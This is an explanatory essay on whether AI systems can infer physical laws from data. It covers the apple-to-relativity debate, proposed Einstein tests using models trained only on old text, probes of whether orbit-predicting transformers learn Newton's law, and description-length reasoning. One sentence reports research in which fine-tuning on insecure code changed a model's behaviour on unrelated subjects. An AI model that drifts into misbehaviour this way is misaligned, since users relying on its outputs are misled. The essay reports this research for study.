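Suppose the webcam records 30 frames a second and locates the apple to within a millimetre. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the total distances fallen at three successive frames, then y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁ gives the acceleration, which is about 11 millimetres per frame squared for an apple near the ground. The errors in the three positions combine to about 2.4 millimetres, so three frames fix the acceleration only to within about 22 per cent. Testing whether the acceleration is constant takes at least a fourth frame, because some constant acceleration fits any three positions.

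General relativity differs from Newton's theory at the Earth's surface by a fraction of about

GM / (rc²) ≈ 7 × 10^(−10)

where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. This is 7 parts in ten billion. Over a one-metre fall it amounts to 0.7 nanometres, the width of a few atoms, and the webcam's error is 1.4 million times larger.

Averaging over many frames would reduce the error, but very slowly. When two theories' predictions differ by d and the measurement error has a standard deviation of s, each measurement provides an average of d²/(2s² ln 2) bits of evidence for the true theory. Here that is about 3.5 × 10^(−13) bits. Collecting one bit would take nearly three trillion independent measurements, or about 3,000 years of video.

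Even this overstates what the video could show, because the reasoner has to learn the strength of gravity from the same video. Making gravity 7 parts in ten billion weaker or stronger in Newton's theory would account for nearly all of the difference between its predictions and those of general relativity. The remaining difference depends on the apple's speed and is roughly 2 parts in ten quadrillion. No webcam video of an apple's motion could confirm general relativity, however intelligent the viewer, and a reasoner that favours the theory must do so because of its prior.

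### titotal's rebuttal

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied to Yudkowsky in 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*. In titotal's reading, Yudkowsky claims that the superintelligence would favour the right theories rather than merely list them, which a monkey at a typewriter could do.

In the rebuttal, titotal grants that the first few frames are very informative. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre shift more than points near its edge, and some markings vanish on one side while others appear on the opposite side. A reasoner could infer from this that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame makes acceleration visible. After that each frame adds less, and titotal asks what frame 21 could reveal that the first 20 had not.

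In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, but two apples in a video fall side by side without visibly drawing together. Two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10^(−12) newtons, which would move each apple about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds. (The rebuttal gives roughly a tenth of that distance because it leaves out the division by the apple's mass, but a webcam could not detect either distance.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Averaging over many videos might not remove the effect of the air, since two neighbouring apples could disturb the flow in a way that pushes them together. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed a ball of about 160 kilograms and a delicate balance in a sealed enclosure.

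A reasoner that knows only the video of the falling apple could explain it in many simpler ways than Newton did. The camera might be in a rocket that is speeding up, or the ground might pull on everything with the same force. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, and a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Over a metre of height near the ground, gravity changes by about 3 parts in ten million under Newton's law and would change by nearly 5 parts in ten million under an inverse-cube law. A webcam accurate to one part in a thousand is not precise enough to distinguish these explanations.

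The rocket example also gives Yudkowsky's view a little support. Einstein built general relativity on the observation that someone in a closed room cannot tell gravity from steady acceleration. A superintelligence that saw how well both explanations fitted the video, and that had explored curved geometry for its own sake, would have some of what it needed to include general relativity among its candidate theories. But the apple's motion would give it no reason to favor general relativity over the other candidates.

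### What else a frame contains

Several readers objected that titotal had reduced each frame to the position of an apple. A picture of 1280 by 720 pixels with 24 bits per pixel holds about 22 million bits, while one reader guessed that the basic equations of physics would fit in less than a kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. The shading on the apple indicates where the light comes from. Drops of water on its skin bend light, and a cheap lens separates colours slightly at the edges of objects. A reasoner might work from the behaviour of light to Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, and then to relativity, roughly as physicists did. Readers also pointed out that most conceivable laws of physics would not allow apples, grass or people who build cameras, so the picture's existence is evidence about the laws.

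The number of bits in a picture is a poor measure of how much it reveals. As titotal points out, an expensive camera with its lens cap on records nothing more useful than a toy one. An ordinary camera records three numbers for each pixel, the total light that gets through a red, a green and a blue filter. Three numbers are too few to reconstruct a spectrum, and the reasoner does not know which frequencies the filters let through, or that light has frequencies.

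The pictures of an apple and of grass in the rebuttal are computer-generated, and the programs that drew them contain neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A reasoner could still argue that someone must have made the pictures and that their maker lives in a world with laws, but it would have to separate those laws from any shortcuts the artist took.

Another reader raised a difficulty that applies even to real photographs. To predict pixels from a theory's laws, the reasoner must also describe what connects those laws to the image, including a planet, an apple, a lamp or a sun, a lens and a file format. Suppose the laws take 8,000 bits to write down and this extra description takes 8 million. A rival theory whose extra description is 1 per cent shorter saves 80,000 bits, so its laws could be eleven times as long and the two theories would still tie in total length. A reasoner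 that penalises every bit equally might therefore choose worse laws because they are easier to connect to the picture.

The bridge's added complexity mainly puts physical theories at a disadvantage to hypotheses that describe the picture as coloured patches. It makes little difference between Newton's theory and general relativity, because they can share nearly the same bridge. A longer video reduces the disadvantage, since one description of the camera serves for every frame. One defender of Yudkowsky guessed that a gigabyte of video might be enough for an ideal reasoner to find the basic laws, but nobody in the exchange did the calculation.

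Newton's theory and Einstein's make practically the same predictions for an apple, so the dispute was about which is simpler. Einstein's field equations fit on one line, although their symbols stand for quantities that take much longer to write out. titotal argued that Newton's law is plainly shorter, and that for an apple in a room a constant downward force is shorter still. The reply was that a constant force takes the least computation but is not the shortest account of how the world works, and that Newton's law looks short only to someone who takes flat space for granted. If general relativity needs even 100 bits more than Newton's theory, about twelve typed characters, it starts at odds of 10^30 to one against, and the video provides almost no evidence to reduce those odds.

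During this exchange, titotal conceded that general relativity may be the simplest theory for someone who knows everything Einstein knew, including Maxwell's equations and the experiments showing that the speed of light is constant. Someone who has seen only three frames knows none of this. The claim about the apple is probably wrong if it means that such a viewer would favour general relativity, and nearly trivial if it means only that the viewer would list it as a possibility. Researchers can still test what a very capable reasoner could have inferred from the physics of Einstein's day.

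### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company Google DeepMind, has proposed such a test. As the programmer Simon Willison notes on his weblog, Hassabis asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. By 1911 Einstein had already published special relativity, his theory of space and time without gravity, and the idea that gravity and acceleration are indistinguishable in a small enough room, so the model would have both to build on.

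Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested something similar in a 2025 essay. He proposed testing a model on a recent discovery that it should not know about, to see whether it starts to ask the right questions. He argued that existing tests reward the ability to answer every question, though breakthroughs come from questioning what others take for granted.

In a fuller version of the test, published in 2026, the developers hand over the system's design and training method before a committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough. The committee assembles the knowledge that preceded the breakthrough, removes everything later, and checks that the system has no other source of information. Testers then present the problems that puzzled scientists at the time. The system may ask for experimental results, and the testers supply any that people could have obtained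 in that period. If the system proposes an experiment that was impossible with the techniques of the time, it has to design another approach. It passes if its final answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or goes beyond it.

Letting the system run experiments answers titotal's main objection, that intelligence cannot replace observations suited to the question. Requiring a final answer means the test measures whether the system favours the right theory, since listing it among a thousand others is not enough to pass.

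The prompt is harder to get right. One suggestion for special relativity is to ask the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But time dilation is one of the theory's best-known predictions, so naming it gives away part of the answer. Choosing breakthroughs from history also guarantees that the available data were enough for someone to make the discovery. If a system passed, it would have matched the best human use of those data, but we would learn little about how it would do on problems where the decisive observation has not yet been made.

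Today's leading models cannot take the test because their training text is full of relativity. Telling them to ignore it does not work reliably. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model told to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier still uses later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only indirectly. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical vocabulary and ask models to reconstruct the solutions, which makes it harder for a model to look up an answer by its name. But the solution is still in the training text, and a model might recognise a problem by its structure, as a physicist would recognise a pendulum described as "a weight on a string". To exclude that possibility, researchers have to train a model from scratch on text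 that predates the discovery.

### Models trained only on old text

Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, a language model with 3.29 billion parameters, on 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. He then trained it further on physics texts and 32,489 question-and-answer examples. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, he left out examples with political opinions or moral judgements to focus the model on science. One version also went through a reinforcement learning stage, labelled "discovery RL", in which a program adjusts the model so that its answers earn higher scores.

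The model's cutoff is less strict than its name implies. The same card describes the extra physics texts as dating from before 1905. These could include Max Planck's 1900 work on packets of energy, which began quantum theory, and the equations Hendrik Lorentz published in 1904, which special relativity also uses. A second card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, states that the standard base model includes some text from after 1900. To correct this, Hla trained a separate version using only physics texts from before 1900 and filtered out anachronisms.

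Talkie is larger, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens from English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports a test that does not depend on a historical breakthrough. The developers gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few short Python programs and asked them to write new ones. Nothing in the training text describes a digital computer. The models did far worse than models trained on web pages, which include a lot of code, but they wrote some correct programs. A few examples can therefore be enough for a model to write something in a notation it has not seen in training. The result is less impressive if the new programs closely resemble the examples, since copying one with a small change would take little understanding of the language.

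Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a third model, TypewriterLM, and compared it with the others. They gave the models multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, where guessing would score about 25 per cent. They also described historical events to the models and asked what happened and when. In the table, an answer about an event is correct if it adds true information to the description, even if the date is wrong.

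| Model | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Cut-off | Science questions correct | Events before cut-off | Events after cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

Qwen3-4B, a modern model with only 4 billion parameters, answered 77.4 per cent of the science questions correctly. Part of that gap comes from the wording of modern tests. Luo and colleagues rewrote questions from another benchmark, about everyday situations, in the style of an earlier century. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent, while that of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 48.2 to 41.2 per cent. Even so, a model that gets more than half of a set of school science questions wrong could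 not plausibly discover general relativity. If it fails, the most likely reason is that it is weak, and we would learn little from the failure about what a stronger reasoner could do with the same text.

Training a bigger model would not solve this, because the supply of old text is fixed. TypewriterLM's training already covered its whole collection more than two and a half times.

Success would also be hard to interpret, because later knowledge leaks into the training data. Without these leaks, the last column of the table should be zero. Talkie can name the American president of 1936, six years after its cut-off. Luo and colleagues traced their own model's leaked information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to the way libraries date journals. A catalogue may list every volume of a journal under the year of the first issue, so including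 a journal founded before 1913 can add decades of later volumes to the training data.

The low percentages probably understate the problem. TypewriterLM gave correct information about only a fifth of the events before its cut-off, so it would presumably also fail to recall most of the later events that had leaked into its collection. The event questions also do not measure the leak that matters most for an Einstein test, which could be a single misdated physics textbook. If one in ten thousand of the collection's tokens were misdated, that would be 5.4 million tokens, or roughly 50 books.

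Modern information can also leak in after the main training, when developers teach a model to answer questions. Hla used answers written by modern language models for this, and the Talkie team used a modern model's judgements. Luo and colleagues were stricter and accepted an answer only if its words, apart from a short list of common ones such as "the" and "this", appeared in a passage from before 1913. A modern model judging general answers preferred the better of their two versions to GPT-1900 in 46.5 per cent of comparisons, so the restriction reduced answer quality relatively little.

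These models are already useful for a more modest question, which is how surprising the future was. Luo and colleagues measured how many bits per byte (nearly the same as per character in English) a model needs to encode the description of an event. For the historical models, this number begins to rise for events around the cut-off and stays higher for later ones, while for a modern model it is roughly flat. The historical models evidently could not infer much of the twentieth century from the nineteenth, although unfamiliar names and vocabulary account for some of the rise.

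### Can a language model reach new axioms?

The AI researcher Tom Zahavy argues that more computing power alone would not let language models pass such a test. He draws on Einstein's own account of physics, in which the physicist begins with experience, leaps to a set of axioms, deduces what follows from them, and checks the results against experience. Zahavy accepts that a modern language model could plausibly carry out the deductions if given Einstein's assumptions, but he thinks it cannot make the leap to the axioms. He argues that before 1915 so little experimental data pointed beyond Newton's theory of gravity that no one could have reached the axioms by generalising from it.

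This is Peirce's problem of where the hypothesis in an abductive inference comes from. In a commentary on Zahavy, the writer Ian Leslie suggests that great scientists often find hypotheses by following deep convictions that do not come from the data. Johannes Kepler believed on philosophical grounds that the Sun must be central. Michael Faraday's Christian faith led him to expect apparently separate forces to be connected, and Einstein was convinced that the universe is a unified whole.

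Leslie offers these cases in support of Zahavy, but they also suggest how a machine might make the leap. A conviction that directs a search is an inductive bias, and we know of nothing that prevents learning machines from having one. The list is also selective. Kepler's convictions led him to fit the planets' orbits between nested geometric solids, which was a mistake, and Einstein spent his last decades on a unified theory that never worked. Convictions help generate hypotheses, but someone still has to test those hypotheses.

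The claim that data were scarce is also questionable. Few observations contradicted Newton's theory, mainly a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit. But Einstein also had special relativity and Newton's law of gravity, each of which summarised many measurements. The two theories conflict because Newton's law has a change in one mass affect every other mass instantly, while special relativity rules out any influence faster than light. Someone who notices this conflict can strongly constrain the next theory without any new observation. Readers who defended Yudkowsky made a related point about Gottfried Leibniz, who objected to Newton's idea of absolute position some two centuries before Einstein. Absolute position lengthens the description of the world without predicting anything, so a reasoner that prefers short descriptions has a reason to drop it.

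Some evidence suggests that AI systems can propose good hypotheses from little information. In one microbiology case, a system given only introductory material proposed a mechanism that matched findings human researchers had not yet published. But the mechanism used existing biological concepts, so the case does not show that a system could replace the concepts themselves. Zahavy doubts that one could, and neither Hla's model nor Talkie is strong enough to settle the question.

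Reasoning from the conflict between Newtonian gravity and special relativity would not have singled out general relativity. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a different theory of gravity that also agreed with special relativity and was mathematically simpler than Einstein's. A superintelligence limited to the physics of 1911 might well have listed both. Nordström's theory predicts that starlight passes the Sun without bending, while Einstein's predicts a deflection of 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree. Astronomers observed during the solar eclipse of 1919 that the light did bend.

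## Does accurate prediction show that a system has found the underlying rule?

Einstein's and Nordström's theories of gravity predict only slightly different planetary orbits. Someone who forecasts those orbits accurately might be using either theory, or neither. Kepler made accurate forecasts in the seventeenth century, decades before anyone had a law of gravity.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

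Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse, with the Sun at one of the two points, called foci, that define its shape. Once an astronomer has fitted an ellipse to a planet's past positions and worked out how its speed varies along the way, predicting a future position is a matter of continuing the curve. Isaac Newton's law instead gives the force between a planet and the Sun:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

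Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The force changes the planet's velocity from moment to moment, and adding up these changes produces Kepler's ellipse. Scientists can also use Newton's law to answer questions that they can't answer from the ellipse alone.

Suppose a star suddenly lost half its mass while a planet was circling it. The planet's past positions all lie on a circle, and extending that curve would give a path that stays on the circle. By Newton's law, a planet at distance r from a star of mass M needs a speed of √(GM/r) to stay on a circle and √(2GM/r) to escape. Halving M lowers the escape speed to exactly the planet's current speed, so the planet would leave and never return.

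Kepler's ellipses still explain more than a fitted curve does. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) compares two ways of predicting where Mars will appear in the sky. One draws smooth curves through its recorded longitudes and latitudes. The other uses a few quantities, such as each orbit's period and elongation, to calculate the positions of Earth and Mars, and then works out the direction from Earth to Mars. In the second method, Mars's path across the sky follows from the motion of both planets round the Sun.

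In AI research, a "world model" is a system's internal representation of the states and rules that generate its data. The system can use this representation for tasks other than the one it was trained on. For orbits, the state is the positions, velocities and masses, and the rule is Newton's law of gravitation.

### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. A foundation model is trained on a large body of data and then adapted to other tasks. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions at weekly or six-monthly intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, so that a transformer with 109 million parameters could predict the next position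 much as a language model predicts the next word.

The predictions were very accurate, even for solar systems that were not in the training data. They accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). At 100 steps ahead, their mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

Vafa and colleagues then applied a test they call an inductive bias probe, which is based on the idea that how a learner extrapolates from a few examples reveals its world model. They made 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The input was always an orbit and the answer was a number calculated from the planet's state, with a different formula for each dataset. They fine-tuned (trained a little further) a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset, then collected all 100 copies' answers for the same new orbits.

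Vafa and colleagues compared these answers across pairs of cases, because many formulas can fit 100 examples and so the answers could not just be marked right or wrong. If two moments have nearly the same masses, positions and velocities, a copy that extrapolates from the state should give them nearly the same answer, whatever formula it has learned. As a benchmark, they used an "oracle", a simple predictor that receives the true state instead of a list of positions. The transformer's answers did not follow the oracle's pattern, and were often similar for very different states and different for very similar ones.

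A more direct test was to fine-tune the transformer to predict the gravitational force itself. Given the true force at 1 per cent of the moments in our own solar system's orbits, it predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then ran a symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, including

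F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five did not contain the distance. The same search found Newton's law all five times when applied to the oracle's predictions.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a collection of heuristics, rules of thumb that each work in a limited range, and applied a different law of gravity to each sample. But the samples were drawn at random from one test set, and one fine-tuned model made all the predictions. The formulas may instead differ because the predictions follow no short formula, so the search returns whatever fits each sample best. A formula containing the cosine of a cosine therefore does not show that the network calculates one.

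The transformer also had a harder task than the oracle, which received the planet's mass directly. A list of positions reveals very little about that mass, because a heavy planet and a light one follow almost the same path round a star. Vafa and colleagues reduced this disadvantage by including the true force at two moments from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Only the distance changes within a system, so two values are enough to work out the other forces. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements reveal both masses. For this transformer, the search returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which weakens with distance but is still not Newton's law.

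### Othello and a walk along a line

Vafa and colleagues also ran the probe on two simpler problems. In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on an 8-by-8 board. The researchers trained a transformer and four other kinds of network on 20 million games, written as lists of moves with no picture of the board. Each network's top prediction for the next move was legal more than 99 per cent of the time, according to the paper's detailed results (its main text gives about 90 per cent). The other problem was a walk along a line of up to five positions, where each move is a step left, a step right or a pause. The top predictions for this problem were always legal.

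For these problems, the researchers gave each state a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned the networks on 100 examples. They measured how consistently a network gave the same answer to move sequences that lead to the same board, and how well it separated sequences that lead to different boards. A perfect network scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0. The Othello transformer scored 0.70 for consistency and 0.62 for separation. A transformer with no previous training on games, fine-tuned in the same way, scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict legal moves had not made the network more likely to generalise by board.

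Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together boards that allow the same moves. Different boards can have the same legal moves, and a network that only has to predict the next move doesn't need to tell them apart. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. On the line, the three middle positions all allow the same moves, so a network only needs to work out whether the walker is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between.

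The LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, did better than the transformer on the five-position line, scoring 0.78 and 0.92 against the transformer's 0.48 and 0.68. This may be because a recurrent network compresses the past into a running summary. A transformer can consult the whole history again at each step, so it does not have to carry the exact position forward.

The probe seems to miss part of what the Othello transformer learned. In a separate test, the researchers trained networks to judge whether the board had more black or white tiles. The transformer that had already learned from games was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one with no earlier training. Predicting moves had evidently taught it something useful about the board, but not enough to affect its guesses when it was trained on 100 arbitrary labels.

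### Three changes that produced a force law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that a transformer can learn Newton's law if it has the right inductive biases. They traced the earlier failure partly to the bins. The network represents each bin by a list of numbers that is random at the start of training, so neighbouring bins are as unrelated as distant ones until the network learns otherwise. Liu and colleagues examined the trained transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released, using a linear probe, which tests whether a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers reproduces some quantity. The best weighted sum for the coordinates had an R² of only 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit came out as four blurred clumps. A network that places planets so imprecisely cannot accurately calculate the distance to the star, and the force depends on the square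 of that distance.

Experiments with simple waves showed how the number of bins, V, and the number of training tokens, D, affect this internal map:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

By this formula, an equally good map with ten times as many bins requires about 14 times as much data. Using fewer bins would reduce the data needed but make the predictions coarser. Liu and colleagues instead removed the bins and gave the network the coordinates as continuous numbers.

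This let small errors grow, because each predicted position becomes part of the input for the next prediction, and some of the simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Bins limit this growth by rounding every prediction to an allowed value. Liu and colleagues next added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict the correct next position from slightly wrong past ones. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins at every amount of data tested. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than bins when data were plentiful, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better.

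The network still did not represent the force precisely. The last change was to its context length, the number of past positions it can use. Newton's law implies that over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Two positions are therefore enough for anyone who can work out the acceleration, which depends on the force. When Liu and colleagues cut the context from 100 positions to two, the R² with which a linear probe recovered the force rose from about 0.9 to about 0.999. For the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse, it fell from about 0.998 to about 0.9. Shortening the context had changed the network's solution from a Keplerian one to a Newtonian one.

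The Keplerian network predicted better over long periods. Fitting an ellipse to many positions averages out their errors, while a calculation from only the last two positions is sensitive to the error in each. Someone who chose between these networks by accuracy would have picked the one that represented the force less precisely.

These results are good evidence that architecture can determine which of two rules a network learns from the same data, but weaker evidence that a network could discover an unknown law. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two because they already knew that Newton's law needs two positions, and they found the force inside the network because they knew to look for it, a limitation they acknowledge. They also simplified the problem by giving every star the same mass, whereas Vafa and colleagues used stars of between 0.5 and 5 solar masses. Two positions give a planet's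 location and velocity, but a third is needed to calculate its acceleration, and from that the star's mass. A network limited to two positions therefore could not have worked out the force in Vafa and colleagues' simulation.

The orbit experiments are also weak evidence about large language models, which learn from text that states Newton's law many times and need a long context to be useful. Vafa and colleagues did run a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading models of 2025. For each of five simulated systems, a model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, without being told that these numbers were forces. Most of its estimates of the force at the other positions were poor. Such models can recite Newton's law, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. However, the test covered only five systems, and developers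 have since released much stronger models. *NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar weakness in a larger test of 56 models that process both images and text. The models did reasonably well on commonsense questions about moving objects but struggled with the Newtonian physics.

### Does fine-tuning erase what it is meant to measure?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning changes a network, so the inductive bias probe may destroy the knowledge it is meant to detect. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained transformer unchanged and fitted only a linear probe to its internal activity. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training distribution, the probe's estimates correlated at 0.91 with the true force. When they fine-tuned the whole network, as Vafa and colleagues had done, the correlation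 was 0.05. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached 0.45, so much of the conversion from positions to forces had taken place in the transformer.

Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning had weakened the network's representation of speed and of distance from the star. They attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This plausibly explains the result of the test on our own solar system, but it explains less about the test on thousands of simulated systems, whose stars varied in mass.

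Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more beforehand than it had. In a simulation of exploding stars, the networks predicted badly, and a linear probe's estimates of the energy were off by 140 per cent on average. Fine-tuning the whole network cut this error to 18 per cent. The network had learned about energy from the fine-tuning examples, so the lower error was not evidence of what it had learned before.

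Vafa and colleagues point out that many different descriptions of the state may be readable from the same network, and a linear probe cannot show which of them the network uses. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that internal components of a network trained on simulated orbits matched Kepler's rule relating a planet's orbital frequency to the size of its orbit. The rule has an exponent of −1.5, and the fitted value was −1.4991. The match is close, but it does not show that the network predicts orbits by calculating forces.

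Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, found that a model that can report a physical quantity may not be able to use it. Better estimates of acceleration did not automatically lead to better long forecasts. But training a transformer to report angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, improved the orbits it generated, even though the part that made the reports played no role in generating them.

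Vafa et al. and Internò et al. may therefore both be right. A network can encode the force in a form a probe can recover and still not rely on it when learning a new task from 100 examples. For someone who plans to adapt the network to new tasks, what it relies on matters more than what a probe can recover.

### Rules that language models inferred from scattered data

Language models have inferred facts and rules that were never stated in their training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between well-known cities and five places with labels such as "City 50337". The five places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, but none of the 25,225 training examples identified them. Each known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden place, and the researchers added noise to the distances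 so that the model could not match them with figures it had memorised.

The researchers then asked which city a label stood for. Averaged over ten fine-tuned versions, the model named the right city 56 per cent of the time without writing out any reasoning. It also used the answer in other questions. Asked to choose a food commonly eaten in "City 50337" from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries, it gave the correct one an average probability of 57 per cent. The model essentially failed when it was given up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of being fine-tuned, again without written reasoning.

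In another task, the model learned from pairs of inputs and outputs and could then write down the function that connected them, even an unusual one such as x + 883. A third task used simulated coins that landed heads either 70 or 80 per cent of the time. The model saw one toss at a time, and telling the two biases apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The probabilities it stated after training were not accurate, but they let the researchers classify the coin correctly for 22 of 24 fine-tuned versions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them.

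The model's inferences were unreliable, and it did not always apply them. Its distance estimates were much worse for cities less than 2,000 kilometres from the hidden place than for cities farther away. A person who had worked out that the place was Paris, and who knew roughly where Brussels was, would not have had this trouble. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the model had difficulty producing distances shorter than any in its training examples. The model was also far from efficient with data, since three exact distances are normally enough to fix a point on the globe, but the researchers did not try to make it efficient.

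These results are compatible with the failure on orbits. GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris in its earlier training, so fine-tuning only had to connect a new label to it. Picking one city out of 1,000 takes about ten bits of information. The orbit transformer had never encountered force as a concept and would have had to construct it from positions. A system that has learned many concepts can more easily find a hidden rule from scattered evidence if the rule is one of those concepts or a simple combination of them.

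Later experiments extended this to models' own behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes 2025 work by Betley and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could say that the code it wrote was insecure. Fine-tuning on such code can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses evidence that models can learn which sources are reliable. When later training data agreed with some sources and contradicted others, models absorbed more from the sources that had been right. The article interprets this as abduction, with the source's reliability as the hypothesis that explains the data.

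### What would distinguish a rule from a set of heuristics?

Testing a network on more orbits of the same kind cannot show whether it has found Newton's law, because fitting an ellipse and calculating the force give the same predictions for those orbits. A useful test needs a case where the predictions differ. Suppose a planet in the simulation by Liu and colleagues is circling its star at a distance of 1, in their units, and a collision raises its speed by 10 per cent. By Newton's law, its new orbit will reach out to a distance of 1.53 and take 42 per cent longer. A network that calculates the force from the last two positions should predict this orbit as soon as both positions come from after the collision. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would be combining positions from two orbits, so its predictions could be wrong until the old positions had dropped out of its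 context. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with a force law would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

Passing that test would not be conclusive, since a network might have a separate heuristic for discarding old positions after a sudden change. Researchers can also check whether answers to different questions fit together. For a circular orbit of radius r, the period T and the acceleration a each give a value for the mass of the star:

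GM = 4π²r³/T² and GM = ar²

If a network uses Newton's law to predict both a planet's orbital period T and its acceleration a, the values of the star's mass calculated from the two predictions will agree. If it learned separate heuristics for periods and accelerations, the two masses need not agree for orbits outside its training data. This check doesn't require knowing the star's true mass, but it can only show that a network isn't using the law, not that it is, because the network's predictions could be consistent with each other and still wrong.

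The number of examples a network needs for each new question is also evidence of whether it has found the underlying rule. A system with Newton's law needs only enough data to determine the unknown masses, while one that relies on heuristics may need a new heuristic and new examples for every kind of question. The more new questions a single law answers correctly, the longer any set of heuristics must be to match it, so Solomonoff's prior gives the heuristics less weight. A short alternative, such as the five-term polynomial that approximates a sine wave, is harder to rule out.

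## How can a reasoner find the exceptions that tell it most?

A reasoner sometimes happens upon a case where two rules give different predictions, because an observation conflicts with the rule it has been using. The observation may be noise, such as a misread dial, or an informative exception that helps the reasoner decide which rule should replace the current one. The reasoner could never correct a mistake if it dismissed every conflicting observation, but it would never settle on a rule if it switched after each one.

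### Listing exceptions or explaining them

Description length offers a way to decide. Suppose a rule gives the right yes-or-no answer in 990 of 1,000 cases. To store all 1,000 answers, one can write down the rule and then list the 10 cases in which the answer is reversed. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose 10 cases from 1,000, so naming the right set takes

log₂(2.6 × 10^23) ≈ 78 bits

or about ten typed characters. A second rule that picks out the same 10 cases makes the list unnecessary. If that rule takes fewer than 78 bits to write down, adopting it shortens the whole description. If it takes more, the list is shorter, and the reasoner does better to treat the 10 cases as noise for the time being.

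For example, the cases might be laboratory weighings, with all 10 exceptions coming from one faulty balance. If each record has 32 columns and the column for the balance has 16 possible values, stating the rule "this column has this value" takes only 5 + 4 = 9 bits. The rule can save bits even if it is imprecise. If the faulty balance made 20 weighings and got half of them wrong, identifying the 10 wrong ones takes another 17.5 bits, and the total of 26.5 is still far below 78.

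A list of exceptions grows as cases accumulate, but a rule that picks them out stays the same length. A 150-bit rule is longer than a list of 10 exceptions in 1,000 cases. If exceptions keep appearing at the same rate and the rule keeps picking them out, the list reaches about 158 bits at 2,000 cases and about 803 bits at 10,000. The reasoner is therefore right to ignore the exceptions at first, but wrong to keep ignoring them once the list is longer than the rule.

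Counting bits also guards against patterns that appear only because someone searched hard for them. Any 10 cases have something in common if you compare enough features. But a rule picked from a million equally long candidates takes at least 20 bits to identify, so its length already accounts for the search.

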